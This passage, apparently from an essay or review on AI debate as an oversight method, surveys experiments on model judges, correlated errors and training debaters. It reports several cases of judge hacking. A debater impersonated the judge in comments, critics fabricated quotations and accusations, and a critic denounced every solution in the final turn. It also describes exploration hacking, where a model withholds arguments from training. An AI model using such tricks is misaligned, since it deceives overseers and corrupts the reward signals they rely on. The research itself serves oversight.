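Real predictors are also imperfect. The judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers trained further on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. They found that the original model was overconfident and that it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants argue for the right answer only half the time. The extra training made it more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts it hadn't seen.

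About 10% of the human verdicts may have been wrong. Random mistakes would average out, but as Irving and colleagues point out, a model trained on human answers can't otherwise do better than its training data. If people tend to side with whichever debater quotes more, for example, the model will learn to do the same.

Rare arguments are another problem. If a kind of argument appears in one debate out of 500, a sample of 851 debates has an 18% chance of containing no example of it. The model judge then has to predict how people would respond without an example, and its average accuracy on similar debates won't show whether it predicts well.

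The judge may also be given arguments unlike those in its training data. The consultants in this judge's training data were people or GPT-4-Turbo. When it first judged a much smaller model trained to imitate them, it sided with that model only 36% of the time. The researchers weren't sure whether the smaller model argued badly or just differently. Debaters' arguments change during training, so developers would have to keep collecting human verdicts on the new debates.

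### Asking a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model may contain information that people lack, such as why the decaf problem matters, and it can use that information if developers ask for its own verdict. "Correct" then means whatever verdict the model reaches after the debate, and its disagreements with people may be improvements or mistakes.

*Judge AI* (2026) describes a legal version of this problem. The researchers gave a language model cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and was formalist in much the same way as a group of students. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on why the human judges departed from the law. They may have been biased or noticed something that the rules didn't cover. The researchers conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes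 about what judges should do.

*Judge AI* also warns that a model may have seen a published case, including its outcome, during training. Debate experiments can have the same problem, because a model that has memorized the answer can give the right verdict even if the debate would have misled someone who didn't know it.

Developers can try to get closer to human judgment by giving the model a persona. Rahman and colleagues made imitation judges this way, and these agreed with the people they imitated in 66% of debates. That figure overstates the resemblance, because the people were right about 70% of the time and the imitations about 78%, so they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes had been unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the people in 68% of debates, compared with 58% expected by the same calculation, so by this measure the persona made the model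 a worse predictor of the person.

Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52% to 65%. But the model may only be playing a role, as with the false beliefs that Carro and colleagues gave to model judges.

### How closely models match people

Many models now agree well with people on simpler grading tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with people who graded answers to questions, and found that 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Pairs of people scored 0.80 on average.

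Such comparisons can make the models look better than they are when people disagree. Suppose each person gives the majority's answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree 68% of the time. A model as reliable as one person agrees with the majority answer 80% of the time, so it seems more reliable than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling people's ratings often has this effect in tests on descriptions of computer code. A fair test would compare both the model and an individual person with the pooled answer.

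In a task closer to debate, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025, *Debatable Intelligence*) had 23 models rate 631 speeches on controversial topics, each of which 15 people had already rated from 1 to 5. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches written by older AI systems. One model gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Lower scores don't change who wins if the judge lowers every score equally, but they may if it is harsher on a particular style.

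The speeches argued for only one side, and the ratings measured their quality rather than whether their conclusions were true. The strongest model judges also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of expert human debaters. The researchers had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it isn't clear whether people would agree.

Models can also miss simple flaws in an argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy and other fields where there is no answer key, and had experts rate them. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already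 contains an "ought". The objection is bad because that premise is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

This was one of that model's largest mistakes, and newer models generally did better. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rater had scored very differently. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Letting a model reason longer before answering made little difference. The researchers suspect this is because models learn such reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

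Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and the comparison uses those ratings, so a model that matched them perfectly would be predicting Cooper's judgment. That may be an excellent standard for philosophical arguments, but it is a different standard from most people's judgment.

### Modelling people's biases

A more detailed model of human judgment could separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its presentation. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* collects the debaters' evidence, the judge's verdict and the judge's reasons. Like the detective-story experiment, it gives each side the same advantage in turn to see whether the winner changes. Its first dataset and models were due for release by September 2026.

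Developers could use such a model to predict what people would have ruled if, for example, neither side had used jargon. This prediction might be closer to the judges' considered judgment, but someone would have to decide which influences to remove. Jargon is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether a judge should give extra weight to a confident speaker, since confidence is sometimes a sign of knowledge. The corrected predictions would also no longer match actual verdicts, so developers couldn't test them simply by comparing the two.

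### Weak models judging strong ones

Researchers also use weak models in place of human judges to test whether debate works. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reported the largest early experiment of this kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, science, logic and images. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

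Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. Comparing debate with letting the judge answer alone gave much less encouraging results. Debate helped most judges when the debaters had read an article the judge couldn't see, but giving the judge the article worked better. On text questions without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

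In some cases the researchers studied, the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In consultancy, judges were as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. This is probably a good trade for training, because a judge that accepts wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

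The researchers suspected that their judge models had less practice at judging debates than at answering questions, which developers train models to do. Training the judges on debates might therefore help. The experiment used no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would have gained more from the debates.

### When a critic helps

Some newer models do better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote an answer, a copy of the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both conditions, so debate couldn't help merely by revealing hidden text.

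The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score combines how often that verdict is right with the share of the answers that deserve it to which the judge gives it. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The table shows how many points debate added, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

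| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

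Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that wasn't enough for debate to help. The judge also had to test the critic's objection. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges often just summarised it.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each behaviour. One problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only checked whether *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic suggested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

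In the other example, a program failed when *n* was 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0. The program contained no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairs, although rebuttals might matter more for debaters trained to use them.

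With only five pairs, it is hard to say which condition matters, because the three pairs in which the critic was better than the judge were also the three in which the judge checked the critic's claims. Those pairs also contained the most capable models. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also depended heavily on the judge's prompt, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler one.

I think the most important limitation is that nobody had trained these critics to win. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so developers could have done about as well by asking the critic alone. They need a judge because a critic trained to win might raise false objections, but these critics rarely did. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from an honest critic, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge could resist a dishonest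 one.

### Errors the judge shares with the debaters

When these critics made mistakes, they usually approved a wrong answer. This may be because a model that overlooks a flaw while writing an answer can overlook it again while checking one. A judge with similar training may miss it too. Suppose a critic misses 30% of wrong answers and the judge alone would miss 40%. Both would miss 12% if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if the judge misses everything the critic misses.

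Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Using a judge from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different companies share errors about as much as judges from the same company.

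This makes it hard to use one model judge to check another. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had no training on human verdicts. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The researchers took this as a sign that debaters had learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants had learned tricks that worked on one judge. But both judges came from OpenAI, so the debaters may also have found weaknesses that the judges shared. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models agreed strongly when judging debates, partly because some came from the same family, but that their consensus didn't reliably match the official scores.

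Developers can also look for contradictions in models' answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this fails when models share mutually consistent errors, though measurements of a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal them. Comparing the model's verdicts with people's, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, can catch errors that models share but people don't. It wouldn't catch the mistake about the coffee study, because most people make it too.

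## What training does to a flawed judge

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters were people or existing models that nobody had trained to persuade that judge. Training the debaters changes the arguments a judge hears, so the judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

The theorems about debate describe equilibria, but training stops when rewards level off or the budget runs out. The debaters may not have reached an equilibrium by then, and they may have given better answers earlier in training.

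### Why play can balance on average and not at the end

Suppose Alice can hide a flaw either in her arithmetic or in her sources, and Bob has time to check only one of them. If she has mostly been hiding flaws in the arithmetic, training teaches Bob to check the arithmetic, which teaches Alice to switch to the sources, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. Over a long training run, each may spend half the time on each option, but the version that developers deploy comes from a single moment, when both may be completely predictable.

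Game theorists measure this kind of learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by using its best single strategy throughout. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines when debaters can do this. A message of *n* binary digits allows *N* = 2ⁿ possible moves, and the best algorithms have an average regret of about √(ln *N* / *T*) after *T* debates. Ignoring constant factors, average regret for 1,000-digit messages falls to 5% after about 280,000 debates.

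Standard algorithms require too much computation in each debate because they consider all 2ⁿ moves. To avoid this, the paper assumes a subroutine that instantly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, with some random noise added to the rewards. A language model has no such subroutine and has to find good replies by trying them.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) shows that learning can be much faster if only a few moves are worth considering. The regret bound then depends on the number of good moves instead of *N*, though the method still needs the subroutine. A move is good if it earns more than every move outside the good group, whatever the opponent does. A lie that always convinces the judge could be a good move. Both papers take the judge's verdicts as given, so they describe how quickly debaters learn what the judge rewards, whether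 or not it is true.

### How training finds the errors

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In debate, this is called judge hacking. A small calculation shows why a judge that never changes is vulnerable to it.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to hard questions. The judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its ordinary wrong ones. Rarely, the model gives a wrong answer with a note that an expert has already checked it, and the judge accepts 95% of those. In each round of training, the model's tendency to give each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

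| Round | Right | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with the note | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.4% | 4% | 80% |
| 23 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 88% |
| 40 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy rises to 96% and then collapses, while the acceptance rate keeps climbing. Developers who don't know the right answers can see only the last column, so they can't tell that they should have stopped at round 4.

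A critic can prevent the collapse without making the judge reliable. If Bob's objections cut the acceptance rate for answers with the note from 95% to 60%, those answers earn less reward than right ones and the model stops giving them, although the judge still accepts most of them. Bob can also make the judge much less reliable without making the model less accurate. If he persuades the judge to reject most right answers, the model still learns to give them as long as the judge rejects wrong answers even more often.

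### Training with and without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first work to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, but didn't rise when consultants improved. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story.

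There was little sign that rebuttal helped. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time in double consultancy, where neither side sees the other's case. They were equally accurate in single-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal. The experiment also couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give true answers, because the researchers assigned each side its answer.

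Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge model solved about two thirds of the problems correctly. The model in training started slightly less accurate but soon overtook the judge.

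In the debate condition, Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. If a fraction *r* of the votes went to Alice, she received a reward of *r* and Bob received 1 − *r*. One model played both Alice and Bob, with private reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In both conditions, the researchers used the right answers only for measurement. A third condition rewarded Alice for being right and served as an approximate upper limit.

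Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, as the table above shows. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

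Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the right answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak matters more, since developers without the right answers couldn't have picked the best moment to stop training.

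Some of that difference may come from slower training. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so the same number of steps put less pressure on the judge. But slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak or the change in how Alice behaved.

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't learn this trick, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

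Tricks like this may spread because they work on any question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to earn the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than her ability to solve them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to fool the judge on any question by training on a few where the judge is easy to fool.

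### What the critic learned

Bob, the critic, also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced but prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

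Even with the limits, Bob didn't become honest. In most runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, because conceding earned him nothing. He behaved the same way when his instructions were to make the strongest case against Alice. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

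The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training brought her back to roughly the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since a goal acquired in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction.

Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But she also started using capital letters and making accusations against Bob. Training improved Alice's answers but made both debaters' arguments less honest.

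### Had training converged?

The win rate can hold steady while both debaters improve at the same pace or cycle through the same strategies. Kenton and colleagues therefore had Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, later versions of either debater no longer did consistently better than earlier ones, and there was no clear cycling.

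This suggests that training had plateaued, though better strategies may still have existed. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for correctly saying whether her answer was right, which he learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob learned to recognise the truth more easily than to convince this judge of it, which may be one reason debate levelled off below the 77.3% that Alice reached when training used the right answers.

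Mathematics may also make debate look better than it would on questions of judgment. A wrong calculation is wrong however well someone defends it, and a critic can often point to the line where it fails. A judgment about whether a research plan is promising may have no such line, and a persuasive objection may be very hard to distinguish from a sound one. In one respect, mathematics could understate debate's value, because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. A judge who saw a flaw in Alice's reasoning still had to work out whether her answer was right despite it.

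When the correct answers aren't known, developers also can't plot the accuracy curve that revealed the problem here. In its post on the experiment, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team expects people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of judging outputs directly. Auditors can catch judge hacking only if they recognise errors that the judge missed.

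### Better answers from a worse judge

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment on mathematics, in which answers kept improving even as the judge got worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, debate produced more accurate answers than training on the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on the right answers. With the stronger judge, which recognised right answers almost perfectly at the start, the methods gave similar results.

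Yet in the longer version of the debate, both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver kept improving anyway, presumably because a right answer was still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

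Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and also give the critic the last word. Developers could penalise critiques that the solver shows to be spurious, or have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The researchers don't know whether such changes would make the game robust or just lead to subtler tricks. They suspect that the rules determine which equilibria exist, and that a model's starting weights and instructions affect which one it reaches. This fits the DeepMind experiment, in which Bob ended up with the same strategy under two different sets of instructions.

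These results come from one run of each method, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into the comparison's. Kenton and colleagues suggest the debaters had little left to learn because they could already solve most of the problems. I suspect the length of the critiques also mattered. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, and the DeepMind critic also dominated until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

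### Does the critic need training?

If the critic helps mainly by pointing out obvious errors, an untrained critic might do just as well. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this without training any models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 messages. They then simulated training by favouring the messages that did best with the judge.

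In this method, called best-of-*n*, a debater draws *n* messages from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. In a pool of *N* messages, the one that ranks *k*th from the bottom wins with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The researchers could optimize the solver more strongly without improving the critic by changing *n* separately for each debater.

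The 28 questions came from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, favouring solutions the judge liked made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, but choosing the critic's most damaging messages made no significant further difference. Adding rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs.

Gould and colleagues don't conclude that training the critic is useless. Their estimates became noisier as they put more pressure on the critic, so they could have missed a small benefit. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics helped by working out examples on which the program failed.

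One of these critiques shows that a false argument can win. The program calculated how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. For a centre with two neighbours, starting from the centre, it gave 6. The critic said that the right number was 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. Both numbers were wrong. The answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one neighbour, and getting from there to the other takes 4 more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but rewarded the critic for a false calculation.

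The DeepMind results, by contrast, suggest that critics do need training. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic. The results may differ because best-of-*n* can only choose among messages that the original model already produces for a given question, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others. A critic that doesn't change is one more thing that model can learn to exploit. I therefore expect training the critic to matter more in long runs, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same problems.

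### Arguments that training never tries

Training can reinforce only the arguments that a model makes. Suppose Bob could refute a misleading medical claim by teaching the judge some statistics, but the model would produce this explanation only once in ten million debates. In a training run of a million debates, the explanation would have about a 90% chance of never appearing. Training would then settle into a state where Alice keeps winning with the misleading claim, although Bob has a better reply.

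Buhl and colleagues distinguish a local equilibrium, in which no small change helps either debater, from an approximate global equilibrium, in which no available strategy would help either debater much. When rewards level off, developers have evidence of a local equilibrium, but their safety case depends on an approximate global one, because the theorems about honest answers apply only there. They note that fast algorithms find equilibria in some games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Much of what a model knows may also be rules of thumb, which might take enormous arguments to spell out.

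A capable model might also avoid certain arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to stop training Alice but keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't withholding arguments. But if Bob is a copy of the same model, he may avoid the same arguments.

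Developers could also sample many answers from a model they trust and check whether any earns a much higher reward than the trained system does, or train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they expect it will require new methods for examining what happens inside a model.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

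Even a perfect judge may be hard to learn from. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most theoretical work has focused on whether a debate can certify a right answer and neglected whether debaters can learn to give one. Proofs about certification usually assume that the debaters know how the judge will respond to every argument. In the new model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and have to learn which one they face from verdicts, without being told the right answers.

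One example has a single yes-or-no question and two arguments that Alice can use. If she uses the sound argument, the judge rules for the right answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the empty one, the judge rules for whichever answer Bob names. A debater who knew which answer was right and which argument was sound could get the judge to rule for the right answer every time. Alice knows neither, so she picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and keeps it until she loses.

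There is a 25% chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument. If Bob names the other answer, she loses and tries something else, but if he names hers, she wins and stays wrong forever. Naming her answer counts as optimal if Bob aims to minimise his losses in the worst case, even though it seems foolish. In the worst case, Alice always has the right answer and the sound argument, so all his strategies do equally badly.

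Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising regret instead, which here means counting only the debates that Bob could have won. He then has to name the other answer, and Alice finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 losses. In practice, training rewards Bob for winning, so he would probably learn to name the other answer as soon as he tried it. The failure is most likely if he never tries it, which makes this another exploration problem.

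They also give an example in which opponents who minimise regret may still answer half of all questions wrongly, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and developers use debate because they don't know how to give AI systems that goal. Two systems that cooperated to maximise the judge's approval could agree on the lies the judge finds most convincing.

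The results about judges who make mistakes are the most worrying. In ordinary learning from examples, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good algorithm's error rate can eventually fall to about 1%. Wrong verdicts can do much more damage in learning from debate. In one example, if every verdict is right, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If some verdicts are wrong, they can make at least one and a half mistakes for each wrong verdict. In harder examples, if the best method makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can lead to mistakes in proportion to *k* × *d*.

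Each wrong verdict can do this much damage because the debaters never see the right answer. But these are worst cases, with the most harmful combination of questions and judging mistakes. The judge in the DeepMind experiment was far from perfect, and Alice still learned to solve more problems than the judge could.

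## Tying arguments to evidence that can be checked

A judge's mistakes do less damage when some disputes don't depend on the judge's opinion. Suppose Alice says that an inspection report contains a certain sentence and Bob denies it. A computer can settle this by searching the report, so neither debater gains anything by learning what the judge is inclined to believe. Program runs, measurements and formal proofs can settle other disputes in the same way, but each settles a narrower question than the one under debate.

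| Check | What it establishes | What the judge still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a quotation to a text | These words appear in this text | What they mean in context, whether the text is reliable, and whether other passages contradict them |
| Running a program | The program gives this output for this input | Whether the output is wrong, and whether the input is a fair test |
| Taking a measurement | The instrument gave this reading at this place and time | Whether the instrument works, whether the place is typical, and what follows from the reading |
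| Checking a formal proof | The theorem follows from the stated axioms | Whether the theorem says what people meant |

For example, a gauge may show that a steel plate on a bridge is 9 mm thick at one point. The debaters can no longer usefully argue about the number, but they can still argue about whether Alice chose the thinnest point and whether 9 mm is enough.

### From short arguments to verified quotations

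Most of the experimental evidence concerns quotations and comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges can't answer questions about an unfamiliar story from general knowledge, and the collection includes an answer key.

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with up to three short excerpts from a story. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts didn't help.

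Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so the same group tried again with rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the excerpts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments too. None of these differences was significant.

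A judge who can read the story, with the most relevant passages picked out, may have little need for arguments. In the experiment with New York University debaters, Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, who saw only the experts' arguments and verified quotations. This time debate did better than consultancy. The hidden story may not be the only reason, because the debates were also longer, the debaters were more skilled, and the judge could ask questions.

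Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got a similar result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each debater wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The table shows how often judges were right in the two experiments where they could not read the story.

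| Judges and debaters | No debaters | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| A model judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

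Some of these baselines are estimates. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without debaters, but in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The figures for people who read the story are also estimates, based partly on how earlier readers answered such questions.

GPT-4 was poor at using evidence in the earlier experiment. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at lying. With GPT-4 as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

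Khan and colleagues also compared 20 AI debaters of different strengths. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The stronger debaters used more verified quotations, which suggests that selecting for persuasiveness partly selected for evidence. But this selection meant choosing the best of a few drafts, which puts far less pressure on a judge than training does. The models also tended to concede when they had to defend the wrong answer, and a debater trained to win would presumably stop doing so.

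### How much of the gain came from the hidden story

People who judged GPT-4-Turbo debates were right 28 percentage points more often than people who saw only the question. A lone consultant accounted for 18 of those points, and adding an opponent accounted for the other 10. The model judge also gained 28 points from debate, but a lone consultant accounted for only 6 of them.

An opponent contributes both rebuttals and quotations, so these figures don't show which helped. At least with human debaters, the benefit doesn't come from revealing more text. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%).

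Who chooses the text seems to matter more. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well. Both percentages are rough because each is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts.

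Khan and colleagues tested the value of the quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The same order held in consultancy. Arguments evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments because people find a debate made only of quotations unnatural to read, and they didn't test human judges on quotations alone.

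This fits the 2022 experiments, in which excerpts helped and arguments didn't. Much of the gain in these debates therefore seems to come from giving the judge well-chosen parts of a text they couldn't otherwise read. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge could see the whole problem, so debate had to help in some other way.

Competition may still be useful for finding those parts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes debates without rebuttals, which look exactly like double consultancy to the judge. Judges were equally accurate with both before the models were trained, but afterwards they were more accurate with the models trained as debaters. Training to beat an opponent apparently taught the models to present more useful cases than training to convince a judge on their own did.

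### Sources, simulations and other tools

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. They expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

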